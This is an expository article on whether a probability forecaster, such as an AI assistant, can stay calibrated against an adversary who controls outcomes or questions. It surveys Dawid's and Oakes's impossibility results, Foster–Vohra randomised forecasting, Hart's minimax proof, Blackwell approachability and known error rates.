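# Can an AI System Stay Calibrated Against an Adversarial Interlocutor?

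## What is calibration, and what can an adversary do to upset it?

Calibration is a standard for judging probability forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated when the things it calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and the same holds for every other probability it states. The idea comes from weather forecasting, and researchers now apply it to the confidence that AI systems attach to their answers.

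Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether she will finish a draft by Friday, and the assistant says it is "80% sure" that she will. She wants the assistant to be wrong, and she controls whether she finishes. Abandoning one draft wouldn't show that the number was wrong, because an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five. She would have to keep asking about new drafts and deadlines until the events the assistant calls 80% likely have happened only half the time, or never. Can she always do this, or can the assistant choose its probabilities so that it stays calibrated whatever she does? In this field, the assistant is called the forecaster, meaning the system that states a probability before anyone knows the outcome. The user is called the adversary, meaning whoever chooses the outcomes, the questions or the evidence to make the forecaster look wrong.

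### Measuring the error

Calibration error measures how far the number of events that occurred differs from the number expected, after grouping forecasts by their stated probability. Suppose an assistant makes ten forecasts. It states a probability of 0.8 for five of them, so the expected number of events is four, and three happen. It states 0.3 for the other five, so the expected number is 1.5, and two happen. The calibration error is |3 − 4| + |2 − 1.5| = 1.5, or 0.15 per forecast.

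Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, write the general formula as

$$\mathrm{calerr}(T)=\sum_{p}\bigl|\,m_T(p)-p\cdot n_T(p)\,\bigr|,$$

where $T$ is the number of forecasts, $n_T(p)$ is how often the forecaster stated $p$, and $m_T(p)$ is how many of those times the event happened. Perfect calibration means that every term is zero. Because of the absolute values, too few events at 0.8 cannot make up for too many at 0.3. Misses at the same stated probability do cancel: an assistant that says 80% fifty times in spring and sees every event happen, then says it fifty times in autumn and sees only thirty, ends the year with an error of zero.

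Mathematicians call this sum the $\ell_1$ calibration error. Qiao and Valiant (2020) point out in *Stronger Calibration Lower Bounds via Sidestepping* that dividing it by $T$ gives the "expected calibration error" used in machine learning. Some theoretical papers, however, use that name for the undivided sum.

### Calibration and accuracy

A calibrated forecaster may know very little. Dagan and colleagues imagine a period in which it rains every day in the first half and never in the second. A forecaster that predicts a 100% chance of rain each day in the first half and 0% each day in the second is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster that predicts 50% every day is also perfectly calibrated, because it rains on half the days. But that 50% is just the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, and doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

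Measures of accuracy distinguish these forecasters. One is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, calculate it for weather that alternates between wet and dry days. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, and saying 100% before wet days and 0% before dry ones scores 0. A third forecaster says 75% before every wet day and 25% before every dry one. It is miscalibrated, because it rains on all of the 75% days and none of the 25% days, but its Brier score is 0.0625, a quarter of the calibrated 50% forecaster's score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which a model answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time, so its calibration error is zero.

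Stating the base rate keeps a forecaster calibrated only if they know it in advance, and an adversary who controls the outcomes also controls the base rate. Once the forecaster settles on 50%, the adversary can make the event happen every time.

### The forecasting game

Theorists study the contest as a game of $T$ rounds. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) gives one of the most recent statements of the rules and traces the game to a 1998 paper by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra. Each round runs as follows.

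1. Both players know the full record of earlier forecasts and outcomes.
2. The forecaster picks a probability $p_t$ between 0 and 1. At the same moment the adversary picks the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Neither sees the other's choice before making their own.
3. Both choices become public, and the next round begins.

In many versions the forecaster must also name beforehand a finite list of probabilities to choose from. This restriction adds little error. Qiao and Valiant observe that rounding every forecast to the nearest multiple of $1/T$ increases the error by at most a constant.

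Either player may randomise. A forecaster might, for example, announce 30% or 60% with equal probability. The adversary may know these odds but not which forecast is drawn. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (2026) states this rule for a fuller version of the game, in which the forecaster sees a question (the "context") at the start of each round. It says that the outcome may depend on the past, the question and the forecaster's odds, but not on anything else the forecaster does in that round. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (2026) keeps the same rule for questions with more than two possible answers.

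The rules also favor the adversary because a guarantee has to hold against the worst adversary for a given forecasting procedure, which amounts to letting the adversary study the procedure before play starts. The forecaster, by contrast, has only the record of past rounds. Dai and Fishelson (2026) note in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* that the forecaster does not know how likely the adversary is to choose a 1 in the coming round. Because both sides' choices involve chance, theorists bound the expected calibration error, which is the average over all the random draws.

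An adaptive adversary reacts to past forecasts. A weaker, oblivious adversary fixes the whole sequence of outcomes in advance and reveals them one at a time, whatever the forecaster says. The user with the unfinished drafts is adaptive because she reads each reply before making up her mind. Someone who writes a list of questions with settled answers before the conversation starts is oblivious.

A trick that Qiao and Valiant call early stopping illustrates how adaptivity helps an adversary. Suppose the forecaster has said 50% a hundred times and the event has happened sixty times, ten more than forecast, for an error of 10. An adaptive adversary can then make the event happen in every remaining round. Whatever the forecaster states from then on, no later outcome can reduce the surplus, so the final error is at least 10. An oblivious adversary cannot react to the forecasts in this way, but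 it may know the forecaster's procedure. The one that Ji and Gu construct simulates the whole game beforehand against the forecaster's average predictions, then commits to the resulting outcomes. Every oblivious adversary also counts as an adaptive one that ignores the forecasts. A guarantee against adaptive adversaries therefore covers both kinds, and an adaptive adversary can do any damage that an oblivious one can.

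### Horizon and rate

The horizon, $T$, is the number of forecasts over which the error accumulates. Each forecast can add at most 1 to the error, so the total never exceeds $T$. The rate is how the total grows as $T$ increases. The notation $O(T^{2/3})$ means the error is at most some constant times $T^{2/3}$, $\Omega(T^{1/2})$ means it is at least some constant times $T^{1/2}$, and $o(T)$ means it grows more slowly than $T$. The table omits constants and shows the total error, with the error per forecast in brackets.

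| Horizon $T$ | Error $T/2$ | Error $T^{2/3}$ | Error $T^{1/2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 (0.5) | 4.6 (0.46) | 3.2 (0.32) |
| 1,000 | 500 (0.5) | 100 (0.1) | 32 (0.03) |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 (0.5) | 10,000 (0.01) | 1,000 (0.001) |

A forecaster succeeds only if its total error grows more slowly than $T$, because the average gap between its stated probabilities and the actual frequencies then shrinks towards zero. If the error grows in proportion to $T$, the average gap stays the same, however long the forecaster plays.

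Zero error is too strict a standard, because even correct forecasts miss by chance. If a forecaster says 50% for each toss of a fair coin, the number of heads in 10,000 tosses will still differ from 5,000 by about 40 on average. This difference grows as the square root of the number of tosses, $T$.

The exponent also determines how many forecasts it takes to reduce the error. At a rate of $T^{2/3}$, the classical guarantee for randomised forecasters, halving the error per forecast takes eight times as many forecasts; at $T^{1/2}$ it takes four times as many. The top row of the table shows that over ten forecasts, as in a single chat, either guarantee permits gaps so wide that it hardly constrains the forecaster.

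### Four powers of an adversary

The game gives the adversary complete control over outcomes and, in its basic form, control over nothing else. Real interlocutors have a different mix of powers. Distinguishing four of them helps because a defence against one may be useless against another.

**Deciding or influencing outcomes.** Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price of a bet serves as a probability, provide real examples. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". These words were part of an $84,000 betting market on what people would say during the call, according to Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025). Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket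 bet* (2026) reports that a trader bet $119 that the temperature in Paris would pass a certain mark on April 15, and made a profit of $21,398 after a sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport logged a spike that no other station in the area recorded. Those sums imply that the market had put the chance at around half a percent. Police were investigating possible tampering but had not established it. If someone did warm the sensor, this would affect calibration as much as a real change in the weather, because the score depends only on the recorded outcome.

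Few people can control the outcome of every event a forecaster might predict. The game gives the adversary this control anyway, so a guarantee that holds in the game also holds against an adversary who can only occasionally tamper with outcomes.

**Choosing the questions.** An adversary can upset calibration without influencing any outcome, by choosing which questions to ask. Suppose an assistant is perfectly calibrated on a hundred questions, giving 80% confidence on each and getting eighty right. Someone who knows which twenty it got wrong can ask only those again, and it will give 80% twenty times and be right on none. The calibration error is then 16, or 0.8 per forecast. Something milder happened with *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a test of expert-level questions with a filter meant to remove those that existing models could answer. The models tested often gave wrong answers with high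 confidence, and their calibration error was high. Some of that error is due to the models themselves, but some probably comes from the filter, since a model that is calibrated on a broad pool of questions will look overconfident on questions selected because models missed them. The exam also differs from the game in an important way, because the models get no feedback after each answer on whether it was right and so have no chance to lower their confidence.

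Even with feedback, this kind of adversary can exploit an assistant that is calibrated only over its whole record. If an assistant states 70% confidence on every tax and medical question, and is right on 90% of the tax questions and 50% of the medical ones, it looks perfectly calibrated on an even mixture of the two. But for a user who asks only about medicine, it is badly overconfident. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) calls calibration on its own a weak guarantee because it averages over the entire sequence.

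An adversary can choose which evidence the forecaster sees. For example, a user who asks whether a young company will survive the year can share three true reports of new customers and withhold a true report of a lawsuit. The forecast goes up, although neither the company's prospects nor the question has changed. True information that someone has selected for its effect on the listener is called filtered evidence.

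How much selective reporting harms calibration depends on whether the forecaster learns the outcomes. If it does, it can notice that companies do worse than this user's reports suggest and lower its forecasts. It could even disregard the reports and stay calibrated, though less accurate, because the procedures that guarantee calibration need no expert knowledge of the subject, as Foster and Hart remark. A forecaster that never learns the outcomes can't correct itself this way, so it has to reason about why it is seeing these reports and no others.

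An adversary who sees the forecast before acting breaks the rule that both players move at once. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) calls such forecasts "leaky" and describes an adversary who makes the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Each forecast is then off by at least 0.5. Errors at the same forecast value all have the same sign, so they can't cancel, and the total error over $T$ rounds is at least $T/2$. The adversary must also control the outcome, since reading tomorrow's rain forecast doesn't let anyone change the rain. Armstrong could see the forecast and control the outcome. According to DL News, he told the people on the call that he had been "tracking the prediction market" on what Coinbase would say.

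According to *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022), an adversary who knows only the odds with which a forecaster randomises among forecasts cannot defeat a suitable randomised procedure, but one who knows the actual draw, meaning the forecast selected, could make choices that ruin calibration. An assistant that types "80%" into a chat window has shown the user the draw, and she decides about the draft afterwards.

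## Can any forecaster stay calibrated against an adversary?

A forecaster can stay calibrated against an adversary by randomizing its forecasts, which keeps its expected total calibration error to at most order $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds. If past rounds fully determine the next forecast, the forecaster cannot stay calibrated, because an adversary who knows the rule can predict that forecast even when both players move at the same time.

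### Why a predictable forecaster fails

An adversary who can work out the forecast, like one who sees a leaked forecast, can make the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Every forecast then misses by at least 0.5, and misses at the same forecast value never cancel because they all go in the same direction. The total error over $T$ forecasts is therefore at least $T/2$.

A forecaster that forecasts 50% in every round never does worse than this, because the number of events is between 0 and $T$ and so differs from $T/2$ by at most $T/2$. So in the worst case, no fixed rule does better than ignoring the record.

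Laplace's rule is a sensible-looking example. After $r$ events in $n$ rounds, it forecasts $(r+1)/(n+2)$. Its first forecast is 1/2, and the adversary withholds the event. The next is 1/3, and the event happens. The pattern continues with 2/4 (no event), 2/5 (event), 3/6 (no event) and 3/7 (event). After ten rounds, the forecaster has said 50% five times with no event, for an error of 2.5. It has also said 1/3, 2/5, 3/7, 4/9 and 5/11 once each, with an event every time, which adds about 2.9. The total of 5.4 is a little over $T/2$.

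An oblivious adversary who knows the rule can do the same damage by simulating the game beforehand. The user with the unfinished drafts could do this by trying each question on a second copy of her assistant first, if the assistant always gave the same reply to the same conversation.

The argument goes back to Oakes's *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985), in which an adversary changes the probability of rain in response to the forecast. When the forecast is $x$, it rains with probability $f(x)$, which never equals $x$. For forecasts below 50%, $f$ adds 50 percentage points, so in the long run it rains on 80% of the days with a 30% forecast. In a comment the same year, the statistician A. P. Dawid gave a version in which the forecast fully determines the outcome. It works like a self-referring sentence that is true exactly when the forecaster gives it a probability below 50%.

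Coarser scoring helps the forecaster only if it is very coarse. Perchet (2018), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration implications and equivalences*, observes that a forecaster can easily match the average forecast to the overall frequency of the event by forecasting, each day, whatever happened the day before. The sum of the forecasts then never differs from the number of events by more than one. But Dawid's adversary still defeats every fixed rule if the forecasts are split into just two groups, those below 50% and the rest, and the average forecast in each group must match the frequency of the event there. The adversary makes the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 50%.

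### The Bayesian who is certain of being calibrated

Oakes was answering a question that Dawid had raised in 1982 in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. A Bayesian forecaster starts with a probability for every possible course of events and updates on each outcome. It is coherent if its probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that no set of bets it regards as fair is guaranteed to lose it money. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster assigns probability 1 to being calibrated.

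The theorem covers not only the usual grouping by stated probability but any rule for selecting days that uses only what the forecaster knows the day before. The rule could select all days, days with a forecast near 30%, or days after rain. If it selects infinitely many days, the forecaster believes with probability one that the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of the event on those days shrinks to zero.

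The proof is short. Call the outcome minus the forecast the day's miss. According to the forecaster's own probabilities, each miss has an expected value of zero, given everything that came before. Divide the miss on the $k$-th chosen day by $k$ and keep a running total. The variance of this total can never exceed

$$\tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac19+\dots\right)=\frac{\pi^2}{24},$$

and a running total whose next step always has mean zero, and whose variance stays bounded, settles down to a limit with probability one. A standard lemma then turns the convergence of that weighted total into the statement that the plain average of the misses goes to zero.

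All of this holds under the forecaster's own distribution. In *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?*, Kim (2024) calls a machine forecaster's calibration "self-assured" when its own probabilities imply it and "truly guaranteed" when the true probabilities do. Laplace's rule, for example, is the rule of a Bayesian who believes that the events are independent and share one unknown chance, which could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. This Bayesian is certain that events will be as frequent after an event as after a non-event. Yet the adversary produces a sequence in which events and non-events alternate, which has probability zero under that belief.

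Dawid found his own theorem disturbing. Suppose a forecaster names, each evening, a temperature that he thinks tomorrow's maximum in Denver is equally likely to exceed or fall below. To be coherent, he must regard the daily results as independent tosses of a fair coin. If the maximum then exceeds his figure on 80% of a long run of days, he must blame luck and keep forecasting the same way, because adjusting his figures would contradict the probabilities he started with. This conflicts with what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, the advice never to give probability zero to something that could really happen. Forecasters are often miscalibrated, yet a coherent forecaster gives his own miscalibration probability zero. Dawid preferred to treat his beliefs as doctors would treat a diagnostic program, relying on them while they work and repairing them when they fail. He admitted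 that this was incoherent and that the repairs might not improve calibration. He also thought it doubtful, though not impossible, that some coherent distribution could be calibrated on every sequence. Oakes ruled out that possibility.

Mark Schervish showed in 1985 that every forecasting rule, including Bayesian ones, fails on uncountably many sequences. Dawid replied that these sequences must still be sparse in some sense, because any computable Bayesian forecaster gives probability zero to the set of sequences that defeat all computable forecasters at once. *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (Belot, 2013) uses a different measure of size, taken from topology, which can be explained with a game. Two players take turns, forever, adding a finite block of 0s and 1s to a growing sequence. The first wants the forecaster to be calibrated on the result and the second does not. On her turn, the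 second player acts as Dawid's adversary until the average miss is at least 0.25 in the low pile or the high one. She can always reach that point, because only finitely many rounds have been played and each new one adds a miss of at least 0.5 in a fixed direction. The first player can repair the record on his next turn, but she then spoils it again, so the averages never settle at zero. Topologists call a set "meagre" if the second player can always keep the final sequence out of it, and "typical" describes whatever holds outside a meagre set. The sequences on which the forecaster is calibrated form a meagre set, so in this sense failure is typical for every forecasting rule.

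This sense of "typical" has little to do with likelihood. A forecaster that always says 50% is calibrated on exactly those sequences in which the event's frequency tends to one half. Such sequences are atypical by Belot's result, yet a fair coin produces such a sequence with probability 1. Still, his argument shows that the Bayesian's certainty depends entirely on their own choice of probabilities, and that a different, equally respectable way of measuring sets gives the opposite answer.

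Bayesians have also defended the forecaster's certainty of being calibrated. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, accepts the theorem and sees nothing unreasonable in it, since it amounts to expecting that in the infinitely far future one will have learned everything there is to learn about tomorrow's rain. He asks which finite run of bad forecasts should count as proof of miscalibration, given that no finite run settles what happens in the limit. He adds that nobody has the probabilities the theorem assumes, because listing them would mean anticipating every future observation and every new theory of the weather. On this view, a person who recalibrates is filling in beliefs that he never fully worked out. In *A subjectivist view of calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) make the expectation of calibration depend on feedback. An assessor who knows the outcomes of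 all earlier events always expects to be calibrated, but one who lacks that knowledge may not.

These replies carry less weight when there is an adversary. The bound of $T/2$ holds after any finite number of rounds, so it doesn't depend on what happens in the limit. The rarity of the bad sequences doesn't matter either if someone is choosing one on purpose. A Bayesian who understands the adversary's strategy is no better off, because any probability she states will be wrong. The event is certain if she states a probability below 50% and impossible if she states 50% or more.

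### Rounding plus noise: Hart's proof

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can stay calibrated against an adversary by randomising. An adversary who doesn't see the draw has to choose a single outcome without knowing which forecast will come up. They circulated the result in 1991 and published it in 1998. *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) reports that several journals rejected it in the meantime, without review, on the grounds that it "cannot be true".

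Sergiu Hart, a game theorist, supplied the simplest proof in 1995, at a lecture that Foster was giving in Jerusalem. It starts with an easier problem, in which the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy. The strategy may be random and may depend on everything that has happened so far, but before each round she can use it to calculate the probability $q_t$ that the event will happen. She must choose her forecast from $m$ values, the midpoints $\frac{1}{2m},\frac{3}{2m},\dots,\frac{2m-1}{2m}$, which for $m=10$ are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. She chooses the value $p_t$ nearest to $q_t$.

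Write $a_t$ for the outcome, 1 or 0. Her miss in round $t$ then splits into two parts:

$$a_t-p_t=(a_t-q_t)+(q_t-p_t).$$

The rounding error $q_t-p_t$ is at most $\frac{1}{2m}$, half the distance between neighbouring values, so over $T$ rounds it contributes at most $\frac{T}{2m}$ to the calibration error.

**Noise.** The part $a_t-q_t$ is pure chance. Given the past, its mean is zero and its variance is $q_t(1-q_t)$, which is at most 1/4. Terms from different rounds are uncorrelated, because by the time of the later round the earlier term is already known, and the later one averages to zero regardless. The variances therefore add up. If she states the value $p$ in $n_T(p)$ rounds, the noise collected at $p$ has a mean square of at most $\frac14\mathbb{E}[n_T(p)]$, and hence an average size of at most $\frac12\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[n_T(p)]}$. The sum of these square roots over the $m$ values is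 largest when she uses all of them equally often, $T/m$ times each. The noise therefore contributes at most

$$m\cdot\tfrac12\sqrt{T/m}=\tfrac12\sqrt{mT}.$$

Together the two parts give

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{calerr}(T)]\;\le\;\frac{T}{2m}+\frac{\sqrt{mT}}{2}.$$

A finer grid reduces rounding error but spreads the forecasts over more values, and noise at one value cannot cancel noise at another. Over 1,000 rounds, the trade-off looks like this:

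| Number of values $m$ | Rounding | Noise | Bound on total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 22 | 272 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 | 5 | 158 | 163 |

Setting $m=T^{1/3}$ makes both parts equal to $\frac12T^{2/3}$, for a total of $T^{2/3}$. The exact minimum is at a larger $m$, about 16 in this example, but it lowers the bound only from 100 to about 95.

So far we have assumed that the forecaster knows the adversary's strategy, which she does not in the real game. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem lets us remove this assumption. The game is finite because, with $T$ rounds, two outcomes and $m$ possible forecasts, each player has only finitely many complete plans, where a plan specifies what to do for every record that could arise. Suppose that both players may randomise over their plans, and that for every strategy of the adversary the forecaster has a reply that keeps the expected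 error to at most $v$. By the theorem, she then has a single strategy that keeps it to at most $v$ against all adversaries. Having a good reply to each strategy does not in general imply having one that works against all of them, but it does here because the game is finite and the players may randomise. Taking $v=T^{2/3}$ completes the proof, and the guarantee covers adaptive adversaries because the adversary's plans may react to past forecasts.

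Hart points out that the proof shows that a good strategy exists but does not construct one. The easy replies in the first half cannot be used directly, because each is tailored to one known adversary. One could in principle write out the finite game and solve it, but with $T=1{,}000$ and $m=10$, for the last round alone a strategy would have to assign odds for each of $20^{999}$ possible records. Recent procedures also achieve exponents slightly below 2/3.

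### A method that a person could run by hand

Foster (1999), in *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem*, gives an explicit procedure. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into $m$ equal intervals and state only their midpoints. For each midpoint, keep track of how often the event happened when the forecaster stated it. A midpoint is in range if that frequency lies within its own interval, and an unused midpoint counts as in range. If the frequency is too high, the midpoint has a surplus, which is the number of events beyond what the upper edge of the interval would allow. If it is too low, the midpoint has a shortfall, counted from the lower edge. In each round:

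1. If some midpoint is in range, state it.
2. Otherwise, find two neighbouring midpoints of which the lower has a surplus and the upper a shortfall. State the lower one with probability shortfall/(surplus + shortfall), and the upper one with the remaining probability.

(The printed article names the wrong pair of midpoints in its second step. The rule given here is the one that its proof requires.)

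Such a pair always exists when no midpoint is in range. The lowest midpoint must then have a surplus, because no frequency is below 0, and the highest must have a shortfall, because no frequency is above 1. So, going up from the lowest, some midpoint with a surplus must be directly followed by one with a shortfall.

The smallest interesting case has two intervals that meet at 50%, so the forecaster says either 25% or 75%. The table shows eight rounds against an adversary who knows the odds in each round but not the draw. The surplus and shortfall are measured at the start of each round.

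| Round | Surplus at 25% | Shortfall at 75% | Chance of saying 25% | Forecast drawn | Event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% | yes |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 75% | no |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 25% | yes |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 75% | yes |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 75% | no |
| 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 75% | yes |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 75% | no |
| 8 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 25% | no |

In rounds 1, 2, 5 and 7 the forecaster picks a single midpoint with certainty, and the adversary responds as Dawid's adversary would. This does little damage, because a midpoint in range has no existing surplus or shortfall, and one round can add at most half an event to either.

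Randomising matters in the other rounds. In round 4, for example, the surplus is 1 and the shortfall is 0.5. If the adversary lets the event happen, there is a 1/3 chance that the surplus rises to 1.5 and a 2/3 chance that the shortfall falls to 0. If he prevents it, there is a 1/3 chance that the surplus falls to 0.5 and a 2/3 chance that the shortfall rises to 1. The sum of the squares of the surplus and the shortfall is 1.25 before the round, and its expected value afterwards is 1.5 whichever outcome he picks. The odds in step 2 balance the two cases, so he gains nothing by choosing one over the other.

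With two midpoints, the expected sum of squares grows by at most 0.25 per round. After $T$ rounds it is at most $T/4$, so the surplus and the shortfall are typically no larger than about $\frac12\sqrt T$. Against a predictable forecaster, they would grow in proportion to $T$. With $m$ midpoints, the sum of squares still grows by at most a constant per round, and the surpluses and shortfalls together total at most order $\sqrt{mT}$. The total error can be up to $\frac{T}{2m}$ larger, because a midpoint that is in range can still be off by half the width of its interval. These two terms match those in Hart's bound up to a constant, so a grid of about $T^{1/3}$ midpoints again gives a rate of $T^{2/3}$.

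After the eight rounds in the table, the event has occurred in two of the three rounds where the forecaster said 25% and two of the five where it said 75%. The calibration error is $|2-0.75|+|2-3.75|=3$, or 0.375 per forecast. That is poor, but even the long-run guarantee for a grid this coarse is no better than 0.25 per forecast.

The two midpoints must be neighbours because the error added by hedging grows with the distance between them. Suppose the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between a low value $p_1$ with a surplus and a high value $p_2$ with a shortfall. If the event happens, either the surplus grows by $1-p_1$ or the shortfall shrinks by $1-p_2$, so the error rises by $(p_2-p_1)/2$ on average. The average rise is the same if the event does not happen. For neighbours, it is $\frac{1}{2m}$ per round. If the shortfall is instead at the low value and the surplus at the high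 one, Qiao and Valiant show that the same coin toss lowers the expected error by $(p_2-p_1)/2$ whatever the adversary does, as long as the shortfall and surplus are each at least one event.

Foster remarks that the randomisation hides only the last digit of the forecast, since the two forecasts are so close together. He and Vohra had come up with almost the same procedure in 1991, but their proof that it worked was very long. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* contains a still simpler variant on the grid $0, \frac1N, \frac2N,\dots,1$. It compares each frequency with the stated value rather than with the edges of an interval, and it randomises between two neighbouring grid points whose errors have opposite signs. The paper calls the principle "backcasting" because the forecaster chooses each number to offset its past errors.

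### Approachability and betting

Foster's proof uses a theorem that David Blackwell published in 1956 about games in which each payoff is a list of numbers instead of a single number. The player wants the average payoff to approach a target set, and the opponent tries to keep it away. If the target is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes, and the current average lies outside it, a plane separates the two. This plane passes through the point of the target nearest the average, at right angles to the line joining them. Blackwell proved that the player can force the average towards a convex target if and only if, wherever the average lies outside the target, the player can choose a move at random with odds that put the expected next payoff on the target's side of the plane, or on the plane itself, whatever the opponent does.

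For calibration, the list contains a signed surplus and a signed shortfall for each midpoint, averaged over the rounds. The target is the set of lists with no positive entries. The odds in Foster's second step are exactly those that Blackwell's condition requires. According to Perchet, the expected distance from the target after $n$ rounds is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt n$.

Putting calibration in these terms has made it easier to extend. *A Geometric Proof of Calibration* (2009) uses Blackwell's theorem to cover any finite number of outcomes, so a forecaster can give probabilities for rain, snow and dry weather together. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (2010) connects the theorem to the study of "regret", which is how much more a player would have earned by always taking the best single action. Any algorithm that keeps regret low can be converted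 into one for approaching a target, and vice versa, so regret algorithms can also be used to produce calibrated forecasts. *Faster Recalibration of an Online Predictor via Approachability*, by Okoroafor, Sun and Kleinberg, is closer to practice. It gives a way to convert the predictions of an existing, possibly miscalibrated model into calibrated ones, even when an adversary chooses the outcomes, with little loss of accuracy.

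*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2018) replaces the scoring rule with a gambler called Skeptic, who bets against the forecasts at the odds they imply. The more money Skeptic makes, the worse the forecasts are. In each round, Skeptic first announces a stake $S(p)$ for every forecast $p$ the forecaster might make. A positive stake is a bet that the event will happen. The forecaster then picks $p$, the adversary picks the outcome $y$, and Skeptic gains $S(p)(y-p)$.

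If $S$ is continuous, the forecaster can prevent Skeptic from ever making a profit. If the stake is zero at some $p$, she states that $p$, so there is no bet. If the stake is positive everywhere, she says 100%, and a bet on the event at that probability can't make a profit. If it is negative everywhere, she says 0%, and a bet against the event can't make a profit either. These are the only cases, because a continuous function can't change sign without being zero somewhere in between.

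Vovk and colleagues get calibration from this by giving Skeptic a strategy that profits from miscalibration. For example, Skeptic bets a small fixed fraction of his capital on the event when the forecast is close to 70%, reducing the stake smoothly to zero as the forecast moves away. If events keep happening more often than those forecasts imply, his capital grows exponentially. He uses a second account to bet the other way, and similar pairs of accounts to cover the rest of the range. Since the forecaster prevents the combined capital from growing, the frequencies can't stray far from the forecasts anywhere in the range. In a simplified version of her method, she looks for a $p$ at which her past errors, weighted by how close the earlier forecasts were to $p$, add up to zero.

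Vovk and colleagues tried this simplified version on 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin. Its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began. They rose again when the ones began, but stayed around 50% for a while before continuing towards 100%.

This forecaster doesn't need to randomise because it meets a weaker standard than exact calibration, which the impossibility result rules out for deterministic forecasters. Vovk and colleagues show that against Dawid's adversary its forecasts converge to 50%, and the event still happens after every forecast just below 50% and after none at or just above it. Exact calibration therefore fails as badly as ever, but the forecaster still meets the weaker standard. A stake that varies continuously with the forecast can't differ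 much between 49.99% and 50.01%, so Skeptic can't profit, and an observer who reads the forecasts to a limited number of digits wouldn't notice anything wrong. Foster's method deals with the same difficulty on a grid, where the record can jump from a surplus at one value to a shortfall at the next without passing through zero. It handles the jump by choosing randomly between the two values.

### Randomising on a fixed grid

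Randomising has a limit that depends on how far apart the possible forecasts are. In *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, V'yugin (2008) considers a forecaster who randomises in each round among values at least a fixed distance $\Delta$ apart. The adversary sees the probability of each forecast but not which one is drawn. The adversary prevents the event if the forecast is more likely than not to be above 50%, and otherwise makes it happen.

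Suppose the adversary prevents the event in some round. The chance of a forecast above 50% is then more than one half. Let $p^+$ be the lowest forecast above 50% that could be drawn and $p^-$ the highest that is not above it. On average, the round adds a shortfall of at least $\frac12p^+$ to the record of the high forecasts and at most $\frac12p^-$ to that of the low ones. The high record therefore falls relative to the low one by at least $\frac12(p^+-p^-)$, which is at least $\frac12\Delta$. When he makes the event happen, the same calculation with surpluses gives the same difference in the same direction. The gap between the two records therefore grows by at least $\frac12\Delta$ per round on average, so they can't both stay near zero. In the long run, the calibration error is at least about $\frac12\Delta T$, and either the high forecasts or the low ones are off by at least $\frac14\Delta$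 per round.

On an evenly spaced grid of $m$ midpoints, $\Delta$ is $\frac1m$ and the unavoidable error is $\frac{T}{2m}$. This equals the rounding term in Hart's bound, so no other way of randomising on the same grid could remove that term. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* reaches the same minimum error without an adversary. If a forecaster may say only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and each event has an independent 5% chance, every forecast is off by at least five percentage points.

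An error of $\frac12\Delta T$ grows in proportion to $T$, so a randomised forecaster on a fixed grid fails by the standard of the forecasting game, like a deterministic one. But with steps of ten percentage points the floor is only 0.05 per forecast, compared with 0.5 for a predictable forecaster, and finer steps lower it further. A forecaster who doesn't know in advance how many rounds there will be can restart on a finer grid each time the number of rounds has doubled. The total error is at most the sum of the errors in the stretches between restarts, and because each stretch is twice as long as the one before, that sum is still of order $T^{2/3}$.

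## How quickly can the calibration error shrink?

The best known guarantee is that the total error grows no faster than $T^{0.663}$, and an adversary can make it grow at least as fast as $T^{0.543}$ whatever the forecaster does. The true exponent is somewhere between these two, but nobody knows where.

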